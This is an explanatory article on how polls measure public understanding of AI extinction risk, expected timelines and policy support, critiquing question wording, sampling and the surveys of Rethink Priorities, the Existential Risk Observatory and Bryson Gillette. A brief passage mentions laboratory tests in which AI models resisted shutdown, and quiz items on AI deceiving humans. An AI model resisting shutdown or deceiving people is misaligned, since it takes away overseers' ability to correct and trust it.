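# Public understanding of AI risk, expected timelines and willingness to act, and how surveys measure them

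## What it means to understand AI risk, expect it soon and act on it

Public opinion on AI risk covers what ordinary people believe and fear about the harm AI systems might cause, including human extinction, and what they want done about it. Pollsters have asked about AI risk far more often since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists 45 American surveys, more than half of them from 2023. Some of their questions concern advanced AI, which covers systems that match or exceed human experts across most tasks. Others concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

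Such polls are often read as showing that the public understands the basic danger of advanced AI but doesn't expect it soon and wouldn't do much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, lists three plausible reasons why this might be so: people avoid reminders of their own death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with information that has no personal reference point. Misjudging exponential growth would lead people to expect advanced AI too late. Fear of death or the lack of a personal connection could keep people from acting even on a danger they thought was close. Not every campaigner agrees that the public understands the danger, though. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, calls the risk "hard to believe, hard to understand, and hard to act on" on its page *Psychology of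 x-risk*.

Surveys can help settle this only if they measure understanding, expected timing and readiness to act separately. Often they instead measure something related that is easier to ask about.

### Understanding the danger

Comprehension means knowing what AI systems can do and being able to follow the claim that they could cause catastrophe. It does not require agreement, so an engineer who has read the arguments and rejects them still comprehends the claim. Someone who believes AI is dangerous because they saw a film may not comprehend it.

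Pollsters usually report people's own ratings of their knowledge. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), an overview by Dreksler, Law and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a 2023 Ipsos poll in which about two-thirds of American and British respondents said they had a good understanding of AI. It also cites a 2018 test in which only 28% of US adults correctly classified Netflix or Amazon recommendations as using AI. The gap between these figures does not measure overconfidence, because they are five years apart and ChatGPT was released in between. But *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a knowledge test, reviews earlier research and finds that self-rated and tested knowledge of AI often correlate weakly or not at all. Some people even claim knowledge of things that do not exist. Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its polls,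 and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about that person. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of self-rating scales, still accepts them as a measure of confidence and objects only to treating them as proof of proficiency.

A good quiz would still cover only part of comprehension. A person who knows that AI picks the next film may still not be able to follow the argument that a system more capable than its makers might escape their control. Instead of testing that understanding, pollsters have often asked whether people agree with a ready-made statement. The best known is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AI Impacts' list, in the summer of 2023, 59% agreed in a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 55% in one by the polling firm YouGov, and 70%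 in a poll of voters that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI.

Such a question is vulnerable to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is given. YouGov, reporting on its own experiments with question wording, describes the criticism that agree/disagree scales inflate support, particularly among people who know little about the topic or have no strong opinion on it. That may include many people when the topic is extinction from AI. The same problem arises in research on conspiracy theories. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* points out that researchers there often measure belief by asking people whether they endorse a statement. A respondent who agrees with a statement about AI risk may have read several books on the subject or never have thought about it.

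### Expecting it soon

A timeline belief is a person's view of when a stated kind of AI, or harm from it, will arrive. Reports on public opinion often give people's level of concern instead, which doesn't show when they expect harm. In a typical item from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, respondents place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" for human society. Someone who picks seven may expect harm next year or in their grandchildren's lifetime.

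Dreksler and colleagues also note that respondents who report concern about an outcome may mean that it is likely enough to worry about, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The samples and questions differed, but such a wide gap probably has more to do with the meaning of "concerned" than with differences between the samples.

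When surveys ask people directly for a date, some of the answers will be guesses. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) within five years, and 24% expected it to take longer. Few of those voters are likely to have had a forecast in mind before being asked. Many respondents will say they are unsure if a survey lets them. When the Brookings Institution asked in 2018 how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years, a quarter were not sure. Yet only 11% of the AI questions that Dreksler and colleagues examined included a "don't know" option.

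People who guess also take hints from the answer options. In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The median answer was 1%, the third-lowest of six options. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and got a median of 15%. Nothing that happened in those three months could credibly have raised people's real beliefs fifteenfold.

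### Being ready to act

Willingness to act is readiness to do something that takes personal effort or sacrifice, such as contacting a representative, giving money, protesting or changing a vote. Policy support is favouring a measure when asked, which requires nothing more of the respondent. Most of what the press reports as public demand for action on AI is policy support.

Pollsters usually ask whether people would support or oppose a pause on some kinds of AI development. The level of support shifts easily. In early April 2023, YouGov found 69% in favour after showing respondents a message that supported a pause. About a week later, with modified questions, it found 58%. Rethink Priorities presented arguments on both sides and found 51%. All three results are majorities, so the approval does not depend on one wording, but none of the respondents had to give anything up for a pause. Dreksler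 and colleagues note that pollsters rarely mention a policy's trade-offs.

Little is known about how far such approval leads people to act. In the overview's database, 88% of questions concern what people know or believe about AI and 7% concern behaviour. One study cited in the overview found that people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications than to support policies allowing them. The gap between approval and political action may be similar or larger. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that Americans' concern about AI was high that year, but fewer than 1% considered it the most important political issue. Better understanding may not increase support either. A meta-analysis of 89 datasets on climate policy, also cited in the overview, found that knowledge of climate change was only weakly related to people's views of the policies,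 while perceived fairness and effectiveness mattered most.

Asking people whether they would protest or write to Congress measures willingness to act more closely, but the answers are still statements of intention, and they come only from people who answer surveys.

### Who answers, and how

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers the population, usually a list of addresses or telephone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom sign up through advertisements or for rewards. The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, compared the two in the summer of 2021 by giving the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, as described in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compares the answers with official figures on 28 subjects, from smoking to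 employment. Estimates from the three probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and those from the three opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points.

The three probability panels shared one large error, overstating turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points. People who take part in surveys are also more politically active than people who don't, so even a good sample will probably exaggerate how many Americans would write to Congress about AI.

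Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person's and each non-graduate's as 1.3. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster has measured. If volunteers on an online panel are more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will leave their views on AI over-represented.

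The margin of error describes how much an estimate would vary if the pollster repeated the survey many times. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a share of 50%, that is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and about 6 for a subgroup of 250. The formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in sample lacks, so its margin must rest on modelling assumptions, as Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains. The pollsters' professional association goes further and calls a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading" (quoted in Langer 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*).

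Small percentages in opt-in surveys are especially hard to trust. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers, which tend to be "yes". If 5% of an opt-in sample say they would join a protest against AI, the true figure could be close to zero.

Answers also depend on whether a question is open, so that respondents answer in their own words, or closed, with a list or scale to choose from. When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2023 for their reaction to AI, 16% gave an answer along the lines of afraid, scared or dangerous. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with the statement "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence", and 55% did. Open questions record whatever comes to mind first, so they miss fears that people hold but do not mention, while closed questions can lead people to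 report a fear they did not have before being asked.

### Why AI is a hard subject to poll on

All of this applies to polling on any subject. The overview by Dreksler and colleagues describes further difficulties specific to AI. It draws on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and on a broader reading of the literature that it describes as non-systematic.

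Survey respondents understand the term "AI" differently. One thinks of a chatbot, another of a robot, and in a British survey from 2019 or earlier, a quarter of respondents thought that AI simply meant robots. The technology also changes between surveys, so people asked the same question in 2018 and in 2023 have different things in mind. Repeating identical questions at regular intervals would at least show how answers change, but according to the overview, published in January 2025, there was no known long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States.

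Researchers have not agreed on how to measure these attitudes either. About 65% of the surveys in the database rely on single questions, whereas established fields would combine several into an index to reduce noise. Sampling is often weak. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments. Academics, governments, companies and campaign groups all run polls, and a group with a cause may word questions or select which results to publish to support it. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that existing polls are "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about AI risks. They were judging polls from before 2025, and they criticize how researchers ask questions as much as how often.

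### How far two groups overlap

The claim that people understand the danger but do not expect it soon means that the same people hold both beliefs. Polls normally publish one percentage per question, and even accurate percentages for two questions do not determine how many people hold both beliefs.

Suppose a share *a* of the public understands the danger and a share *b* expects advanced AI soon. The share that does both is at most min(*a*, *b*), because the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group. It is at least max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), because the share in at least one group, which is *a* + *b* minus the overlap, cannot exceed 1.

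With 60% grasping the danger and 30% expecting advanced AI soon, the lower bound is max(0, −0.1), which is zero, and the upper bound is 30%. All of the following publics would produce the same two headlines:

| | No overlap | Beliefs unrelated | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the danger and expect it soon | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Grasp the danger only | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Expect it soon only | 30% | 12% | 0% |
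| Neither | 10% | 28% | 40% |

The second row shows the people the claim describes, who could be 30% or 60% of the public. Everyone who expects advanced AI soon has failed to grasp the danger in the no-overlap case and has grasped it in the full-overlap case, so a campaigner would want to do quite different things in each.

The bounds are sometimes informative. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 results, 70% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority and 54% expected AGI within five years. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 24% of voters held both views, and at most 54% did. That is weak evidence against the claim in its simplest form, because people can agree with a statement without understanding it, and the lower bound would fall to zero if acquiescence or guessing had inflated the two figures by a combined 24 points. In the same results, 49% supported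 a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. For three views, the lower bound is the sum of the percentages minus 200, which here is negative, so the share of voters holding all three could be anything from zero to 49%.

To find the actual overlap, a researcher has to ask the same people both questions and publish a cross-tabulation, a table that counts how many gave each pair of answers. Even then, acquiescence can inflate the overlap, because people who agree with whatever an interviewer says will agree both times.

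A cross-tabulation also cannot show whether one belief leads to the other. If people who expect advanced AI soon are more willing to act, the early date may have moved them, or people who follow politics and technology closely may be more likely both to expect it soon and to be willing to act. Separating these explanations requires a survey experiment. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to read, say, a forecast of early arrival or a text on something else, then compares the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so the text explains any difference larger than chance would produce. This also works within an opt-in panel, and *Sampling II*, a set of university course notes, observes that experimental effects often carry over from such panels to probability samples better than plain percentages do.

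## Naming AI as a danger unprompted and agreeing when asked

In the spring of 2023, about 4% of Americans picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, 12% included it in a list of three possible causes, and 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three figures come from paid volunteers on one survey website, Prolific, in polls less than two months apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

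The 12% comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that considers it "imperative to educate the public" about the risks of AI (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). The group therefore has an interest in showing that awareness is growing. The other two figures come from Rethink Priorities.

### The Observatory's open question

The Existential Risk Observatory measures unaided awareness, meaning whether people name AI as a danger in answer to an open question that doesn't mention it. Respondents list, in order of probability, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who puts AI, "robots" or "computers" anywhere on the list counts as aware, but "technology" does not count. Each wave has about 300 respondents, all adults living in the United States who are fluent in English. The April 2023 wave had 350, according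 to the Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*.

| Wave | Named AI | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 |
| April 2023 (350 respondents) | 12% | ±3 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 |
| Summer or early autumn 2026 | 34% | ±5 |

Otto, who reports the surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, announced the 24% as that day's result in a forum post, dated 29 December 2025 in Otto's list of posts. The Observatory has since added the 34% in a retrospective update on the summer of 2026.

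The margins of error use the formula for a simple random sample. For the December 2025 wave, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300), or 4.8 percentage points, so the range is 19% to 29%. The margin for a change between two waves is larger because both waves contain error. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so for the rise from 15% to 24% it is √(4.0² + 4.8²), or 6.3 points. That 9-point rise is more than chance would normally produce, and so is the later rise of 10 points, which has a margin of about 7. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise.

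These calculations assume random selection, but Prolific's users are volunteers. In a comment on the Observatory's first study, Peter Wildeford, who reviewed Rethink Priorities' polls on AI, warned that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated" and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If the same kind of people answered every time, this skew would distort the estimated level of awareness more than the trend. But if Prolific's users have followed AI news more closely than other Americans since 2022, awareness has risen less in the country than in the series.

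Otto calls the method "rough" and reports that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Otto doesn't consider the 24% "a very meaningful number" by itself, although the post's title applies it to the whole American public. The post concludes that awareness is robustly rising, and the figures support this at least for Prolific's users. It also concludes that an appreciable minority is *concerned* about extinction from AI, but the question doesn't measure concern. People can list a cause of extinction because the form has three boxes to fill, without worrying about it.

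Commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* raised a different objection, that someone who knows the case for extinction from AI well but thinks three other causes are more likely would count as unaware. Otto replied that this probably matters little, because hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction.

British data suggest that the limit of three answers may matter more than that. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put almost the same question to 1,452 adults on Prolific for Rethink Priorities, and 1,302 of them named exactly three causes. Few may have been seriously worried about all three, but anyone who thought of AI fourth could not list it. Elsey and Moss also found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. They suggest that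 these voters may have had room to list AI because they named climate change much less often than others did.

Elsey and Moss weighted the sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same share as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25%.

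### Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

Rethink Priorities ran two larger polls of Americans in 2023, with 2,444 respondents in April and 2,407 in June. It advertised the June poll as "a survey about current attitudes" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. To produce national estimates, it used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method models how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicts the share who agree for each combination of these traits, and averages the predictions, weighted by the number of adults with each combination. Rethink Priorities also checked how often people use the internet, which the model leaves out, and found that it hardly changed the results.

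In the April poll reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), respondents chose the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. AI came last of the five specific threats, with 4%. Nuclear war had 42%, and a pandemic had only 8%, three years after COVID-19 arrived.

An estimated 67% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, which is a central premise in most arguments that it could cause extinction. As mentioned above, only 9% rated extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and only 22% within fifty.

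This pair of results comes closest in the two polls to testing whether people see the danger but expect it late. Extinction within ten years is also extinction within fifty, so the 13-point difference is roughly the share of adults who saw a serious chance of extinction in the next fifty years but not in the next ten. They made up more than half of everyone who saw a serious chance within fifty years. But in April 2023, 78% of adults did not rate extinction even moderately likely within fifty years, a far larger group than those who saw only a distant danger.

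The time limit may have lowered the numbers. When YouGov asked a similar question that month without a limit, 44% called extinction from AI "very" or "somewhat" likely. Some of those people may have been thinking of a very remote future.

Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause in AI development, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Only 22% thought extinction moderately likely within fifty years, so at least 29% of adults supported a pause without holding that view. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more of them wanted a pause. People who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause, but so were people who worried about AI in general or expected it to do more harm than good. Support for a pause is therefore poor evidence that someone has accepted, or even heard, the argument about extinction. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that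 some answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot.

In June, Rethink Priorities tested the statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published with the signatures of prominent AI researchers and executives. Of the respondents, 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and 58% supported it while 22% opposed it. It sensibly varied which question came first and which end of the scale respondents saw first, but everyone still judged the same statement. To measure acquiescence, the pollsters would have had to give some respondents a statement with the opposite meaning.

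The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 in the June poll was 15%, but answers varied widely. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people ruled extinction out completely, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to 26%. Rethink Priorities doubts that respondents fully understood what their percentages implied. Otto similarly noticed that many people in the Observatory's surveys gave a probability, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see the risk from AI at all.

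### Why people disagreed

People might reject the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement because they find it confusing, think it is false, or believe the danger is real but far off. To find out why, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, allowing more than one theme for each.

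The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more. The statement's wording encourages this objection by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and one respondent wrote that "it's not nuclear war bad". Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. A further 21.6% wrote that AI was not yet a threat.

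For some people in this last group, the disagreement was clearly about timing. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". That person evidently knew the claim and was tired of waiting for it to come true. Others thought the danger was decades away or "very far ahead in the future". Their answers fit the idea that people can understand a danger without expecting it soon.

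But some respondents who wrote "not yet" may not have understood the argument. One reasoned that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, so "it feels like we're not close to this". That is an opinion about timing, and it doesn't show whether the respondent could explain why a much more capable system might be dangerous.

The 21.6% is about 74 people, or 7% of everyone Rethink Priorities recruited for the study. This figure probably understates how much timing mattered, because many of those who preferred other priorities also cited urgency. One wrote that environmental change would cause extinction "way way sooner" than AI. Since 7.9% of the explanations raised both themes, the share that raised at least one is 36 + 21.6 − 7.9, or about half. Few of these people also denied outright in their explanations that AI could cause extinction. They might well support some action on AI while refusing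 to rank it with nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". That conclusion follows only if dangerous AI is far away, or if people could prepare for it quickly once it was near. Someone who expects it in forty years might still want governments to act today if they thought preparing would take thirty. Campaigners could therefore argue for urgency without predicting that dangerous AI will arrive soon, as Rethink Priorities suggests they do.

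Clear misunderstandings were less common. In 8.8% of the explanations, respondents argued that humans would keep control of AI, often saying that a program can only do what its programmers tell it. Another 5% thought AI incapable of harm, typically because it has no feelings or consciousness. The two groups together include at most 47 people. But respondents had no reason to mention a mistaken belief unless it explained their answer, and those who agreed with the statement may have held just as many.

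The percentages are rough because Rethink Priorities did not weight this sample, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. Among the younger half, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half. People also tend to find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, so someone who says AI is too far off might raise a new objection if a convincing forecast removed the first.

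### Where the gap comes from

The simplest explanation for the gap between naming AI and agreeing that it is a danger is that a closed question reminds people of AI. The best evidence comes from Britain. In 2023, YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 17% chose AI. When Elsey and Moss asked a year later without a list, 9% named it. YouGov's respondents mostly chose two causes and Elsey and Moss's mostly named three, which should have lowered YouGov's figures. Climate change did score lower on YouGov's list, with 38% against 58%, but AI and some other threats scored higher.

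Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it a plausible danger once they see it mentioned. Or they may think of it but not say so, for fear of looking silly.

People who hide a fear of AI to avoid looking silly may still attribute it to others. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll therefore asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their fear, but Rethink Priorities acknowledges that they may equally have overestimated other people's.

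A reminder doesn't always produce a higher figure. In April 2023, both organisations were surveying Americans on Prolific, and the Observatory's open question turned up AI three times as often as Rethink Priorities' list did. Respondents could name three causes in one survey and choose only one in the other. AI might be the second or third choice of many people and the first choice of very few. How much a question demands of respondents can matter more than whether it mentions AI:

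| Question to Americans, April to June 2023 | Mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely cause of extinction | Yes | 4% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Yes | 9% |
| Three possible causes of extinction within 100 years | No | 12% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Yes | 22% |
| Risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Yes | 59% |

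Agreeing that something should be a priority requires the least conviction. A respondent can put the chance of extinction at 1% and still sensibly want governments to reduce it, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. So the 59% doesn't contradict the lower figures, and it isn't the share of Americans who "believe in" extinction from AI.

More recent figures show the same thing. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), compared with the 34% who named AI unprompted in the Observatory's latest wave a few months later. The samples are too different for a close comparison, but the two results are compatible, because a person can name AI as one of the three most probable causes of extinction and still think all three unlikely.

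A larger sample would make the Observatory's trend more trustworthy. Rethink Priorities has considered asking a similar open question in Pulse, its large survey of American adults, but decided that collecting so many written answers would take too much time and money.

Even with a perfect sample, the Observatory could not tell whether people can follow the argument. Someone who writes "robots" may be remembering a film, and someone who writes "computers" may mean a failure of the power grid, but the Observatory counts both as aware of existential risk from AI. Agreement with a statement shows even less, since the respondent doesn't have to think of the word. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, many just repeated that AI was risky. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously."

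Another respondent disagreed, admitted to not fully understanding AI, and asked why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". This person had at least found a step in the argument that needs defending, which is why a capable system might prevent its makers from switching it off. Yet Rethink Priorities' June poll would have counted the first respondent among the 59% and the second among the 26%. A quiz can test whether people know what AI systems can do, but to find out whether they follow the argument, a pollster would have to ask them how AI might cause extinction and read their written answers.

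## A national poll with a knowledge test

In autumn 2025, the American communications firm Bryson Gillette tested what 2,000 US adults knew about AI and asked them when they expected more capable systems and whether anyone should build such systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows how the respondents' knowledge relates to their opinions.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned the survey and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It promoted the results alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which Nolan (2025) reported on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Signs of public alarm were clearly useful to its campaign, but the full tables also contain results that don't help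 it, such as majorities who see good reasons to build superhuman AI.

Bryson Gillette reached people online, by text message and through a panel between 29 September and 5 October. It says it selected all respondents at random and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Its description does not name the panel or the source of the phone numbers, so it is unclear whether this was a probability sample.

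### Sixteen questions about what AI can do

The test listed 16 abilities. For each one, respondents chose whether AI already had it, would gain it within two to three years, in four to nine years or in ten or more, or would never have it. They could also answer "not sure". Bryson Gillette counted the correct answers and sorted people into three bands:

| Band | Correct answers | Share of adults | Who was in it |
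|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12–16 | 24% | 47% aged 55 or over, 72% white, 53% college-educated |
| Moderate | 8–11 | 61% | Similar to adults overall in race, sex and ideology |
| Low | 0–7 | 15% | 36% aged 18–34, 23% Hispanic, 78% without a college education |

The low band has only about 300 people, so its margin of error is nearly 6 points even if the sample was random. For the high band, with about 480 people, it is 4.5 points.

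Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. Just under half judged correctly whether it can deceive humans, and fewer judged correctly whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. These two abilities matter most to the argument that people could lose control of AI. The person who asked Rethink Priorities why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off" was asking about AI's ability to prevent its shutdown.

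Bryson Gillette decided which answers were correct. Hardly anyone would dispute its answer on film recommendations. But an engineer who knows of laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown, and considers those tests contrived, might answer that AI can't yet resist shutdown and be marked wrong, while someone who has never heard of the tests but assumes the worst about AI would be marked right. The test therefore measures suspicion of AI as well as knowledge, and one lucky guess can move someone from 11 correct answers to 12 and into the high band. Some of the link between high scores and worry comes from the way the test is scored.

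Low scores are ambiguous too. A person who answers "not sure" 16 times gets zero, as does someone who is confidently wrong about everything. People who click through without reading will also tend to score low.

### Reasons for and against superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop each kind, and possible harms as reasons not to. These are some of the results for superhuman AI:

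| Share calling it a good reason | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not to develop:* potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| *Not to develop:* AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| *Not to develop:* power concentrated in whoever creates it | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| *To develop:* abundance and an end to scarcity | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| *To develop:* solving major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
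| *To develop:* ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be due to chance. The Future of Life Institute concludes that people who know more about AI tend to recognize both its upsides and downsides, and want tighter safeguards.

The low scorers' answers varied little from item to item, though. Between 48% and 59% of them called each of the six benefits and six harms a good reason, compared with 53% to 79% of high scorers. On average, low scorers endorsed the harms 25 points less often than high scorers did, but they also endorsed the benefits 8 points less often. People who are unsure or aren't paying attention would produce this pattern.

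Inattention alone can't explain all of the difference between low and high scorers. High scorers endorsed the harms more often than the benefits, by 75% to 62% on average, while low scorers endorsed the benefits slightly more often, by 54% to 50%. If the low scorers were a mix of people with the high scorers' opinions and careless respondents who picked "good reason" equally often for benefits and harms, the careless respondents would shrink the gap between harms and benefits but not reverse it.

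The question's wording might have reversed some answers. Respondents had to say whether extinction was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% of all adults called it a bad one. Some of them presumably find extinction far-fetched, but others may have read the question in a hurry and meant that extinction is bad. The same mistake wouldn't change answers about benefits, since curing a disease is both good and a good reason to build something. If low scorers misread the question more often, the poll understates how many of them see the danger.

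### Whether anyone should build it

A separate question avoids this problem. Bryson Gillette asked how developers should proceed and classed people as "not bought in" if they chose "never" or chose to proceed only after confirming that the technology can be controlled and made safe. This group made up 56% of adults for expert-level AI (57% in another of the firm's tables) and 64% for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who chose "never" and 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was confirmed to be safe. Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher.

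Opposition to superhuman AI again rose with the test score, from 49% of low scorers to 64% of moderate and 72% of high scorers. A misread question is unlikely to explain that 23-point gap. For expert-level AI, the published gap is 26 points, but the table contains a mistake. It lists 71% of high scorers as "not bought in", 20% as "ambiguous" and 18% as accepting development under current conditions, which adds up to 109%. Given the overall figure of 57% and the sizes of the score bands, the 71% should be about 62%, which makes the true gap about 17 points.

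Respondents also rated several approaches to regulation separately. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73%, and an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe by 64%. The share who refused to accept superhuman AI was also 64%, and the press reported both results. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) cited the figure as support for the pause, while Nolan cited it for the view that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe.

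Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Nolan reports. He subtracted the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible" from 100%. That 95% includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, 16% in the ambiguous group and a few who gave no clear answer. The poll shows firm objections from 64%, though most of these other respondents may also dislike the idea of a race. When Gallup offered a choice between safety rules and the fastest possible development, 9% chose speed.

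Bryson Gillette asked only about policy support, not willingness to act. But respondents had at least considered the possible downsides of a pause, because they had just rated curing diseases and keeping up with other countries as reasons to develop superhuman AI. In all, 59% considered competition a good reason, so at least 23% must have accepted that reason and still supported a pause.

### When they expected it

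Of the American adults polled, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute introduces the first figure as "the majority", though it is slightly less than half. It calls the five-year date "still quite soon", while Bryson Gillette, describing the same answers, writes that people think superhuman AI will take "much longer". Most people would call both dates soon. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports similar medians of two years for artificial general intelligence and five for superintelligence.

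These answers count against the idea that the public sees the danger but thinks it is far away, but they don't refute it. Overall, 66% of adults called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 49% expected such systems within five years, so between 15% and 49% held both views. The idea could therefore be true of anywhere from 17% to 51% of adults, the share who saw extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI but didn't expect it within five years. Bryson Gillette could settle this by publishing a cross-tabulation of the two questions, but its subgroup tables sort people by test score, party, age, income and experience with AI.

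When asked how the development of advanced AI would turn out, 77% of high scorers thought that somebody would build superhuman AI, compared with 66% of moderate scorers and 54% of low scorers. Since 79% of high scorers also considered extinction a good reason not to build it, at least 56% of them must have held both views. For low scorers, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2%.

### Telling people about AI before asking

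Respondents read descriptions of both technologies before giving any dates. The text on expert-level AI listed tasks such as diagnosing patients and running a company's strategy, and named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as working on it. The text on superhuman AI said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks".

Descriptions like these help respondents picture the same technology, but they also contain hints. A reader who learns that four famous companies are building something will probably expect it sooner than a reader who has to guess who might build it. Both texts mentioned benefits and risks evenhandedly, but the second gave only one view of the transition's speed, that it could be fast.

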